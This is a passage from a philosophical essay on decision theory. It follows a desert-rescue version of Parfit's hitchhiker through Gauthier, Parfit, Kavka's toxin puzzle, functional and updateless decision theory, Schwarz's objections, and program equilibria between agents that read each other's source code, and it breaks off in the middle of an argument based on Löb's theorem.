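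Bad luck can make an assurance more like a failed threat. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the payer will learn in town that a free rescue helicopter had been minutes away. If it does, paying would leave it $1,000 worse off than if it had never promised, so by Gauthier's test it may refuse. This driver would still expect a profit of $300 (0.8 × $1,000 – $500), but she would refuse to drive if the chance of a helicopter were above 50%.

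Gauthier's solution is to judge the policy of giving and keeping risky assurances as a whole. An agent that has gained from the policy overall has a reason to keep even the assurances that turn out badly. But this seems to require a series of bargains, because a one-shot bargain has no other gains to set against the loss.

Gauthier's view gets the payer out of the desert only if the payer's code will actually make this comparison in town and act on the result, even though it could have $1,000 more by refusing. It isn't enough that the payer ought to use his test.

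### Rational to acquire, irrational to act on

Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) replied to Gauthier's defences of this view. Parfit stood by his own view that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

In one of his cases, two transparent people are stranded on an island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The victim protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a lapse, the bully threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, the victim should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he will die.

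Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but he later required that the agent still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. Parfit then added to the example that the victim would have died long ago without the disposition. Acquiring it therefore did make his life go better, so he should apparently still die for a coconut. The same problem seems to affect the test in *Assure and Threaten*, since dying now is better than having died long ago.

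Gauthier could require that a disposition still be useful when the person acts on it. The victim could then hand over the coconut. But Parfit points out that this would also permit people to break promises once they had the benefit. In the rescue, a disposition to pay is worth $999,000 to the payer in the desert, but once they reach town it costs them $1,000 and gains them nothing.

Another of Parfit's cases, adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling, involves a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now pointless and prepares to leave. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts does no good, and Parfit finds it very hard to believe that burning them is rational merely because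 it results from a useful state of mind.

Paying is much less strange than burning the manuscripts, since the payer understands what it is paying for. Parfit also grants that Gauthier's view has some appeal when applied to promises. But he would say that paying, too, is an unwelcome side effect of a disposition worth having.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier answers that this kind of objection treats action too much like belief. A useful belief can still be false, because truth is a standard independent of how we reason. Gauthier denies that particular acts have a similar independent standard. He thinks a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go best, taking into account the options it opens up, and an act is rational if such deliberation selects it. Parfit thinks an act can be judged by whether it is better for the agent at the time. This seems to be their main disagreement,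 and the rescue case can't settle it because they agree about every payoff.

Parfit and Gauthier also agree that the payer should acquire the disposition to pay. Parfit's view therefore leaves the payer just as rich as Gauthier's does, provided that the payer can become disposed to do something it considers irrational. That is easy for a program that can edit its own code. A person may need to believe that paying is rational, and Parfit admits that without such a belief, people might need hypnosis or drugs to acquire some useful dispositions.

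### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) shows why simply deciding might not be enough. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions will put $1,000,000 in your account at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Whether you drink it doesn't affect the payment.

You would accept a day of illness for $1,000,000, so you have a good reason to *intend* to drink. But in the morning you will either have the money already or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you know that you always act on your reasons, you can't form the intention, just as Parfit's traveller couldn't decide to pay because he knew that he wouldn't. Offering you $2,000,000 wouldn't help, because a larger reward gives you more reason to intend to drink but no more reason to drink.

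Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin, and that if you accept this, you can form the intention to drink it and get the money. He argues that you would accept a much nastier arrangement, in which someone ties you to a couch overnight and puts a tube in your mouth, with a time lock that releases the toxin at eight. A miserable night and a day's illness would be worth it for $1,000,000. Surely it would be better still to make up your mind to drink it and skip the night on the couch.

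Gauthier's imagined opponent agrees that making up your mind would be better, if you could do it. But the ropes work even if you think drinking the toxin is irrational, and making up your mind may not. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, similarly denies that drinking is rational just because intending to drink is. He rejects both Gauthier's argument and another that treats the intention as a promise to oneself.

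The rescue is stricter than the toxin puzzle in that your intention has to last. The scholar checks only what you intend at midnight, so if you lost that intention at one in the morning, you would get the money without the illness. But the driver checks what your program will do in town, and won't give you a ride if you would lose the intention on the way, however sincere you are in the desert.

### Can an intention be a reason?

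An intention to pay would be much easier to form if it could itself give the payer a reason to pay. Mintoff (2002) thinks this possibility deserves to be taken seriously in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* His main example resembles the rescue. Someone offers you $30 now to mow his lawn while he is away for the next ten weeks. You aren't friends and may never meet again. It seems a rational person could sincerely agree, take the money and then mow the lawn, even though mowing it would have been pointless without the agreement.

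Mintoff compares several explanations of how the intention could make mowing rational:

- **The intention removes the alternatives.** Deciding would be like handcuffing yourself to a stove. Mintoff objects that an intention is something you can reconsider and reason from, while handcuffs are not. If you truly can't do otherwise, he thinks you aren't acting intentionally, so your behaviour is neither rational nor irrational.
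- **The intention changes what you prefer.** You might value sticking to your decisions, for example. Mintoff objects that this could make you stick to a decision after learning that another option is better, even if changing your mind would cost you nothing.
- **The intention leads you to make preparations.** Someone who decides to holiday in France puts down hotel deposits, which makes staying at home more expensive. But driving to the house and unloading the mower doesn't make the mowing any more attractive.
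- **The intention is itself a reason.** Mintoff calls this the commitment account and gives Gauthier's view as an example.

He also sets aside the idea that intentions are just combinations of desires and beliefs. He concludes that the commitment account deserves a closer look, but leaves its defence for another occasion. Howard Sobel, a philosopher he discusses, thought that account made intentions work like magic.

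This argument by elimination starts from the premise that a rational agent could sincerely agree to mow the lawn. That is plausible for ordinary people, who have consciences. But the payer has no conscience beyond what the dollar figures include, and Kavka's puzzle casts doubt on whether such an agent could make a sincere agreement.

For a program, the commitment account also requires code in which the stored intention affects the output in town without changing the dollar values. Such a program is easy to write, and the driver would rescue it. Someone who agrees with Sobel can accept all this and still say that the program makes a mistake when it pays.

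### Why not just pay?

Carlsmith's question about the bomb, which DiGiovanni answered with the mother and the $5, makes the same point as Gauthier's argument about the couch. A payer that would otherwise get nothing should be willing to spend almost $999,000 on a device that forces it to pay, and it would save that money if it could pay without the device. Carlsmith adds that your survival shouldn't depend on having a bomb handy, and suggests learning to make and keep commitments, which is a more portable skill.

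This skill would clearly be good to have, but that doesn't show that the payer has it. While a bomb works on anyone who wants to keep their arm, a decision alone works only on an agent whose decisions survive a change in its incentives. Carlsmith's suggestion therefore depends on whether the agent is already like this or could become so through practice.

Carlsmith suspects that the remaining dispute is mostly verbal. Everyone agrees that it is better to be someone who pays, and they disagree only about whether to call the payment "rational" or "an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition". This seems right about Gauthier and Parfit. But DiGiovanni also doubts the factual claim that intending to pay makes you someone who will.

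DiGiovanni accepts that everyday intentions often work. If you plan to go to the gym, the effort you have already made helps get you there, and if you promise to keep a secret, your conscience makes you reluctant to tell it. He finds it hard to imagine anything similar making him leave $1,000 behind when he can see both boxes are full. He therefore worries about "fake commitments", where people overestimate what their intentions can achieve. They give up money to honour an intention but never got the benefits of a real commitment, because they could always have decided otherwise.

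In the rescue, someone could make this mistake in two ways. They might feel committed in the desert but refuse to pay once in town, in which case the driver sees this and leaves them behind. Or they might pay out of loyalty to an intention that didn't influence the driver, perhaps because she rescues everyone. The second mistake can't happen with a driver who reads the code accurately and rescues only those who will pay, because anyone who pays her had the disposition she was looking for. DiGiovanni's warning matters more when the other party can't read the payer so well.

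One of Carlsmith's readers asked whether a payer that had really committed itself would have any decision left to make in town. Carlsmith replied that people don't usually think of commitments as removing choice, since keeping a promise is still a choice. But this is also why DiGiovanni is suspicious. If the payer can still choose, something has to explain why it will choose to pay.

### One commitment for every case

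In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes handling all such cases with a single commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. He calls this the "great commitment" and invites readers to make it. A traveller who has made it arrives in town and wishes she could keep the $1,000, but she can't bring herself to refuse to pay.

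Schmied says this gives the same verdicts as the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares without the claim that paying is rational. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" would study how we should force our future selves to be irrational. This is very close to Parfit's position, with one general disposition in place of many particular ones. (Schmied says it isn't his own preferred way of looking at the matter.)

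Schmied thinks people can make such a commitment because thoughts are physical events that affect later thoughts. Telling yourself tonight to get up early can make you do it even if you don't feel like it in the morning. But this often fails, and a commitment can require giving up far more than sleep. Schmied accepts that in an extreme case, where a predictor has made a mistake, it could require someone to burn to death, and that it is an empirical question whether anyone could go through with this.

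He also calls the great commitment tautologically good. Even if it is a tautology that you should commit to whatever it is good to commit to, that doesn't show that counting to three commits you to anything. To get the ride, the payer needs code that works out which commitments would have been good and then follows them.

Even a real commitment may come too late. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a reader called dxu points out that a CDT agent that rewrites itself still ignores correlations from before the change. Suppose the payer can rewrite itself at noon, but the driver ran her simulation at eleven and included the noon rewrite in it. At noon the payer can't affect a finished simulation, so by its own standards it gains nothing by committing to pay her, and it doesn't commit. The driver foresaw this at eleven, so she doesn't come.

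Schmied answers this kind of worry by saying that nobody has been predicting humans in enough detail for it to matter. That may be true of humans, but a driver could have obtained a program's source code long before the program committed itself to anything.

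## The case for paying because the prediction depends on the same decision

Some arguments for paying start from the fact that the driver's simulation and the payer in town run the same program on the same input. These arguments don't require the payer to bind itself before the driver looks at its code.

### Choosing an output

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* begins with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Suppose you know exactly how each is built and which keys someone pressed. By the usual rules for causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects), you should then learn nothing more about the Venus display from the Mars display. But if you haven't done the sum yourself and you hear that Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that Venus shows it too. You can infer this without any signal between the planets because both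 displays depend on the answer to the sum, which you didn't know. Yudkowsky therefore gives the answer its own place in the graph, with an arrow to each calculator.

The payer's program, run on the input "you are now in town", is a calculation with one answer. That answer appears first in the driver's simulation and again at the cash machine, where the payer acts on it. Under timeless decision theory, the payer should choose as though it controlled the answer itself, and therefore both the simulation's result and its own action.

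A correlation between an action and an outcome isn't always a reason to act. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a gene that makes people more likely to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the death rate in both groups, but chewers die more often overall because most of them have the gene. Yudkowsky argues that a CDT agent would bind itself in advance to take one box in Newcomb's problem but would see no point in binding itself to avoid gum. He takes this as evidence that the two problems differ in structure. The predictor's forecast depends on what the agent will decide, whereas having the gene doesn't depend on the decision to chew gum.

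In functional decision theory (FDT), the later version of the theory, Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. A CDT agent imagines a different act and its effects. An FDT agent imagines a different output from its decision procedure, changes everything that subjunctively depends on that output, and holds the rest of the world fixed.

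### The calculation at the cash machine

Suppose the driver reads the payer correctly 99% of the time. An FDT payer that has just arrived in town reasons as follows:

1. It models the situation with five variables: the town output, whether the driver reads it correctly, her prediction, the ride, and the money. The town output affects both her prediction and what the payer does in town.
2. Its input is "you are now in town", so the town output is the variable it gets to set.
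3. It sets the town output to "pay". There is a 99% chance that the driver foresees this and the payer ends up with $999,000, and a 1% chance that she leaves it behind with nothing. The expected value is $989,010.
4. It sets the town output to "refuse". There is a 99% chance that she leaves it behind, and a 1% chance that she rescues it by mistake and it keeps $1,000,000. The expected value is $10,000.
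5. It outputs "pay".

An EDT agent would use the same two figures in the desert but drop them on reaching town, whereas the FDT payer keeps them. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain, a CDT agent responds to an observation by updating its beliefs, while an FDT agent responds by changing which output it sets. On reaching town, the payer learns which decision it is making, but its calculation still includes what happens in the desert.

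Their worked example is the problem with two transparent boxes. If the agent would take both boxes when the second one is empty, then its expected payoff is $990,010 if it would leave the $1,000 when both are full, and $11,000 if it would take it. So the agent leaves the $1,000, even though it can see the million.

### What if the payer does update?

In his entry on the hitchhiker, Yudkowsky writes that a timeless agent pays "even without the updateless feature", meaning even if it updates its beliefs when it arrives. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the agent pays because it doesn't make that update. Whether an agent that does update would still pay is not obvious, and depends on the order in which it carries out its steps.

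Suppose an FDT agent first sets its output for when it is in town, and then conditions on being in town. If it sets "refuse", it can be in town only because the driver mispredicted its choice, and it has $1,000,000. If it sets "pay", it has $999,000. It therefore refuses, as an EDT agent does.

Now suppose the agent first conditions on its arrival in town, then sets its town output, and then recomputes everything that depends on that output. Its arrival is still evidence about background facts, such as whether the driver read it correctly. But the agent doesn't hold its arrival fixed, because whether it arrives depends on the town output. An agent that expected to pay will conclude that the driver almost certainly read it correctly. Such a driver would have left it in the desert if its output were "refuse", so it pays. This fits Yudkowsky's explanation, in which the timeless agent reasons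 that it would have died in the desert had its algorithm output "refuse".

Under the second method, the payer's choice depends on what it expected to do. If it was sure it would refuse, it concludes on arriving that the driver misread it. It then reasons that if it output "pay", she would misread that too and leave it behind, so it refuses, as it expected. With a 99% accurate driver, the updating payer pays only if it previously gave itself more than about a 1% chance of paying. An FDT payer that doesn't update avoids this problem because its answer is the same whatever it expected of itself.

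### Choosing a policy from the desert

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before certain observations and follows it after making them. In the rescue, it compares two policies from the desert. If the driver predicts perfectly, the comparison is short:

- **Pay if rescued.** The simulated copy pays, so the driver takes the payer to town, where it pays her and keeps $999,000.
- **Refuse if rescued.** The simulated copy refuses, so the driver leaves the payer in the desert with $0.

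The updateless payer adopts the first policy and follows it in town. Unlike the policy-evidential agent of Everitt and colleagues, it doesn't re-evaluate its plan after each observation. Whether following the plan is still rational once the payer has seen the town is a separate dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they too prefer to define FDT over policies rather than single acts, though the choice doesn't affect the problems they discuss.

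An updateless payer still needs a way to evaluate policies. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's genes. No commitment the agent makes after birth can affect its genes, so the best policy by CDT's standards, even when chosen in advance, is to take both boxes.

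In the desert, too, if the driver ran her simulation last week, a CDT payer comparing policies this morning will adopt the policy of refusing, just as it declined to authorise a transfer once she had finished simulating. It would adopt the policy of paying only if it judged them from a time before the simulation. An EDT payer comparing policies this morning still adopts the policy of paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the value of information to argue for this way of choosing. An EDT agent knows that it will refuse to pay once it learns it has been given the ride. Suppose that, before the driver runs her simulation, someone offers the agent a hood that will stop it from learning whether it is in town until it has decided about the $1,000. With a 99% accurate driver, the hood raises its expected payoff from $10,000 to $989,010, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,010 for it. Yudkowsky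 and Soares find this alarming, since an agent can always ignore information it doesn't want to act on. An updateless agent would pay nothing for the hood. This is a good argument against EDT, but it doesn't count against CDT, because a CDT agent refuses to pay the driver with or without the hood and so wouldn't buy it either.

### The payer might be the simulation

In the running example, we have so far assumed that the payer in town is the real one. If the payer can't be sure of this, even CDT can recommend paying, because a copy that outputs "pay" causes the rescue. The payer's credence *q* that it is the copy only has to be above about one in a thousand.

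Cooper and colleagues work through the same argument for Newcomb's problem. When *q* is one half, taking one box is better than taking both by $499,500. They also explain how their argument differs from theories like FDT, in which the agent treats itself as affecting both the prediction and the real choice at once. In their argument, the agent affects only one of these, depending on whether it is in the prediction or making the real choice.

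In the rescue, *q* depends on what the payer's program does. If the program refuses and the driver never errs, the original never gets to town. Any instance of the program that receives the input "you are now in town" must be the copy, so *q* is 1, and refusing loses the rescue. If the program pays, the copy and the original both receive this input, so the natural value of *q* is one half. Paying is then better by ½ × $999,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,000. CDT recommends paying in both cases, so a CDT payer that reasoned this way could not settle on refusing.

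Choosing *q* is harder when the predictor is unreliable. Cooper and colleagues model a 75% accurate predictor as someone who tosses a coin. On heads, she fills the opaque box at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box based on what the simulation does. This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and has to say how likely each result is. "Halfers" would give the agent a one in four chance of being the simulation, and "thirders" would give it one in three. Both are hundreds of times higher than the payer needs.

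The argument also depends on what the driver simulates and what the copy wants. First, the copy's experience has to match the original's. If the payer in town has a receipt with a number the driver couldn't have known when she wrote the copy's input, the payer knows that it is the original, and by CDT's standards it should keep the money. The copy has no receipt, so it can work out that it is the copy, and it outputs "pay". The driver makes the trip and loses $500. Cooper and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with twins who wear differently coloured shoes. Each twin knows which one she is, although their choices are still correlated.

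The copy must also care at least a little about the original. When *q* is one half, paying is better as long as the copy values a dollar for the original at more than about a thousandth of a dollar for itself.

Finally, there has to be a copy with experiences. A driver who can read code might prove that the output is "pay" without running the program, just as a programmer can often tell what a few lines will print. Nobody has the experience of standing in town while she writes the proof. The same is true if she relies on statistics. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians where a predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps because she has seen the church membership lists, the library records or everyone's bowling scores. These records don't have experiences, so the chooser can't be one of them, and Neal concludes that the chooser should take both boxes. He would say the same about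 a simulation without experiences, since anyone who knows they are conscious knows they aren't such a simulation.

| How the driver predicts | FDT | Updateless EDT | CDT with doubt about being the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the code, and the copy shares the payer's experience | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Runs the code, and the copy has no experience | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Proves what the code will output | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
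| Uses statistics about similar travellers | Usually refuse | Pay if they are accurate enough | Refuse |

The FDT entries for proof and statistics are less certain than the others. A correct proof about the town output seems to depend on that output, but Yudkowsky admits that his theory is incomplete for computations that reason about other computations without running them. Bowling scores don't depend on the town output, but statistics about travellers who run the same program might, so the entry for statistics says "usually".

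Cooper and colleagues suggest that self-location might work even without a simulation. Perhaps whether you should think you might be something depends only on how that thing behaves. The payer could then think that it might be the driver's prediction, however she arrived at it. They prove that, for a wide range of problems, one can assign such beliefs so that CDT permits the policy that is best in advance. The proof requires the prediction to vary smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each act. They also show that some problems have no reasonable assignment when the prediction can jump. Such jumps can arise in ordinary cases, since a driver who broke even at a 50% chance of payment might rescue every program at or above that figure and none below it.

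This result is impressive, but it makes the argument less persuasive as a reason to pay. A conscious simulation plausibly can't tell that it is one, but it is much less plausible that the payer should wonder whether it is a step in someone's proof, unless it already wants a reason to pay.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says FDT gives "insane" recommendations because it tells agents to act on possibilities no longer open to them. In the rescue case, he would object that the payer is already in town and can't choose to have been left in the desert. He admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

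Schwarz also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares describe what the agent imagines. In ordinary English, if the payer refused now, it would be in town with $1,000,000. But if the driver predicts perfectly, FDT evaluates refusing by considering only a scenario in which the payer is stuck in the desert and never gets the chance to refuse. Schwarz noticed this in a related case and recommended that they talk only about what would be the case if FDT gave a different output, not about what would happen if the agent acted differently. His recommendation seems right, and following it makes the theory sound less like common sense.

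Schwarz tidied up a case suggested by D, a commenter on his post. Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog on Monday. On Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that, before paying, she had worked out whether returning the $9 would be the right choice under FDT, and that she would have paid him only $10 if it weren't. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9, because that leaves him with $11 rather than $10. Few people would think he should, although the structure is the same as in the rescue. The example suggests that some of the appeal of paying the driver comes from gratitude and the size of the benefit.

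The most common argument for FDT is that its followers end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Suppose 1,000 travellers who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse each meet a 99% accurate driver. On average, 990 of the first group reach town and 10 of the second.

| | Travellers who pay | Travellers who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone in the desert | $989,010 | $10,000 |
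| Average over those who reach town | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |

Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on the first kind of measure. He thinks it is somewhat better to ask which theory does best across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He thinks CDT generally wins on this test. One commenter objected that a refuser who faces a perfect predictor never gets to make the choice. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind, and with a 99% accurate driver there are ten refusers in town.

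Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains more generally that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes imagining that someone imposes a theory on a whole population and measuring how well its members do. This measure would favour paying if someone imposed the theory before the driver ran her simulations. But a causal theorist could reply that this assumes the choice should be judged from the desert, before the driver makes her prediction.

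Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid the problem by setting aside cases like the eccentric who pays people for following EDT. They consider such cases unfair, but think it is fair to reward agents for what they will predictably do. Schwarz answers that a causal theorist will also call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome depends on what is already in the box. Everyone can agree on the figures in the table above and still disagree about which row matters.

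The claim that any agent would choose to follow such a theory has an exception as well. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients*, a reader describes a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. You submit a program to play against timeless agents, who each have a 50% chance of meeting your program and a 50% chance of meeting another timeless agent. If you submit a CDT program, they still cooperate, because they expect 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Your program defects and gets 6. A timeless program would have got 5, so even a timeless agent would submit the CDT program. Yudkowsky replied that he meant his claim only for problems where others respond to what you decide, and not to how your decision depends on theirs. The driver responds only to your output in town,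 so his claim covers the rescue.

### Your father's decision

If you treat yourself as setting the output of a function, you may also have to treat other people's past decisions as depending on yours. In Schwarz's Procreation case, you know that having children would make you miserable, and you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would probably never have existed, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore seems to tell you to have children, which leaves you with a worse life than someone who follows CDT.

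One reply from commenters was that the comparison is unfair, because a CDT agent can be childless and happy, while for an FDT agent the alternative to misery is not existing. The other was that your father can't have faced the same choice, because your decision is supposed to affect whether you exist, while his doesn't affect whether he exists. Schwarz answered that he had said only that you have reason to *believe* your father faced the same choice, and you can have reason to believe this even if it is false.

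Yudkowsky and Soares's formula supports a further reply. In it, the agent sets FDT's output only for one particular set of beliefs and observations, so your decision carries over to your father's only if he had the same ones. It is hard to say how similar two people's inputs have to be, but the payer doesn't face this problem, because the driver copies the payer's program and inputs exactly.

Schwarz also doubts that agents need a new decision theory to do well. He would design a CDT agent with different desires, such as concern for others or a strong sense of pride. One of his readers objected that this blurs the difference between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them. Changing the agent's desires also changes the problem, because the dollar figures in the rescue already include any value the payer puts on keeping its word.

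### Supposing a false sum

The most serious difficulty concerns step 4 of the FDT calculation. If the payer's program outputs "pay" on a given input, that is a mathematical fact, like 123 × 456 = 56,088. Imagining that the program outputs "refuse" on the same input therefore means imagining a mathematical falsehood. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible.

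Schwarz points out that mathematicians do reason from false suppositions when they want to refute them. They suppose that there is a largest prime number, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. But anything follows from a contradiction. If the payer reasoned this way, it could derive both that the driver would have left it behind if the program had output "refuse" and that she would have rescued it. It would have no reason to assign refusing one figure rather than another, so it could not compare $989,010 with $10,000.

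He adds that an agent's probabilities become incoherent if it supposes that a function has the wrong output while remaining certain of arithmetic. It is also unclear how much else should change. Supposing that FDT gives a different output in the rescue might require supposing that it also gives a different output in Newcomb's problem. An agent might then choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

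Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a good account of counterpossibles, but they reply that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also needs to work out only how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's own output were different. People seem to do this well enough when they know someone is predicting them. In the formal theory, Yudkowsky and Soares take a graph of what depends on what as given, and they describe working out such a graph from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

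The comparison with mathematicians fits only a payer that is still uncertain what it will do. Someone who wonders about the twin prime conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, and a payer that hasn't finished deliberating doesn't know its town output either, so reasoning about both answers seems harmless. But FDT is supposed to recommend paying even to a payer that is sure it will pay, and to consider refusing, this payer has to suppose something it knows to be false. A sensible graph is easy to draw for the rescue itself, because the driver runs the payer's own program. It is harder to draw when two programs are merely similar, or when the driver reasons about the code without running it.

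Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares suppose a mathematical falsehood. The payer could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who pays in this situation", which is an ordinary supposition, since some possible agents pay and others don't. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, that the agent imagine running a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor has examined the function the agent actually runs. For the prediction to match the act, the agent would still have to imagine that its actual function behaved differently.

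In the rescue, however, we can keep the prediction and the decision consistent without breaking any rule of arithmetic. We can suppose that the payer had a different program from the start and that the driver ran a copy of it. She would then have seen a different output for ordinary causal reasons. But a payer already in town can't choose which program the driver received, because that choice had to be made before she saw it.

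## The case for treating the program as the move

By the time the payer reaches town, nobody can change which program the driver examined. Game theorists who study agents with readable source code therefore start from an earlier choice, in which a designer writes the payer's program and submits it. On this view the program is the designer's move, and the payment in town is only the program's output.

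If the driver is sure to run the program, even a designer who follows CDT will submit one that pays, so treating the program as the move adds little to decision theory so far. But game theorists also treat the driver as a player, who decides whether to look at the code and what would satisfy her. She and the payer's designer each have to take the other's decisions into account.

### Cooperating with a copy

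This approach grew out of the prisoner's dilemma. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a version in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever the other player does, so two players who each want their own highest payoff will both defect.

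In the program game, each player's program receives the other's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each found a program that makes cooperation stable: if the other program is equal to this one, cooperate, and otherwise defect. Ariel Rubinstein presented the idea again in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, as did Moshe Tennenholtz in a 2004 paper, "Program equilibrium". (A program that makes this comparison needs access to its own text. Writing the text inside itself would seem to go on forever, but programmers have a standard trick for writing programs that reproduce their own code.)

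If both players submit this program, the texts match and both get 3. If one of them switches to a different program, hoping for 4, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the switcher gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes Howard's discussion of an older argument for cooperating. According to that argument, two perfectly rational players are like the psychological twins, and their likeness gives each a reason to cooperate. By contrast, McAfee and Howard's program checks for a match, so a designer who changes the submission causes the other program to act differently, and nobody needs an unusual decision theory to see the point of cooperating.

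Unfortunately, the check fails if the text of the two programs differs at all. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment, a note to human readers that the computer ignores, to one program. The two programs still do the same thing, but they now defect against each other. Two designers who wrote the same idea in different programming languages would also get 1 each. Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot and compare a world full of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

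A driver could use the same method and rescue only payers whose code matched a file she carried, but she doesn't need to. If she did, she would leave behind an honest payer whose code differed from the file only by a comment.

### Why the rescue is easier

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players are tempted to defect and each needs some assurance about the other. In the rescue, only the driver needs assurance, because the payer already has everything it wanted from her by the time it acts. She also has no temptation to cheat, because if the payer is going to pay, she makes $500 by driving and nothing by staying away.

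The two programs can therefore be very simple:

- **The payer's program:** in town, pay.
- **The driver's program:** run the payer's program on "you are now in town", and drive if it outputs "pay".

If looking at the code is free, the two programs form a program equilibrium. A payer's designer who switched to a program that refuses would get nothing instead of $999,000. The driver would gain nothing by driving without looking, since she would still make $500. Her program calls the payer's, which calls nothing, so the simulation ends. Because she checks what the payer's program does rather than how it is written, comments and the choice of programming language make no difference.

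*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses a similar pair of programs in a trust game. One player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the other. Sent money doubles to $6, and the receiver either keeps it all or returns $4. The receiver's program always returns the $4. The sender's program first simulates the receiver's program twice, with different random numbers, and sends the money only if it returns the $4 both times.

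Running the program only once would leave room for cheating. Suppose the receiver's program is randomly greedy a quarter of the time. It would pass a single check three times in four and then make $3 on average, for an overall average of $2.25, more than the $2 it gets by always being fair. With two checks it passes only nine times in sixteen, and its overall average falls to about $1.69.

The driver doesn't need the second run, because the payer has much more to lose than to gain by refusing. A program that randomly refused to pay once in a million times would, on average, save a tenth of a cent but lose about a dollar's worth of rescues.

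### When each program reads the other

The payer doesn't have to read the driver's code, but doing so could save it $1,000 if it meets a driver who rescues everybody. It could run the driver's program on a simple program that always refuses to pay, and pay only if the driver would leave that program behind. This simulation also halts, because the simple program doesn't simulate anyone.

If the payer tries to predict how the driver will treat it by running her program, her program runs the payer's, which runs hers, and so on forever. Two players in the prisoner's dilemma who both try to simulate each other have this problem from the start.

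Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move. When two of these programs play each other, they start a chain of simulations, and each program in the chain has a chance ε of being the last. If ε is 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average. The last program cooperates without running a simulation, and each program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate.

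A program that always defects can still exploit this one with probability ε. It gets 4 when it succeeds and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. Cooperating yields 3, so defecting does no better as long as ε is at most two thirds. A designer would want ε to be far smaller than that, but a smaller ε means a longer chain.

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, rather than simulating the opponent. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. It never cooperates with a defector, provided that its proof system proves only true statements.

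It is much less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and it is natural to think that they wait for each other and both defect. In fact they both cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. Applied to the FairBots, the argument goes as follows:

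1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If P were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true.
3. The formal system can establish step 2 just from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

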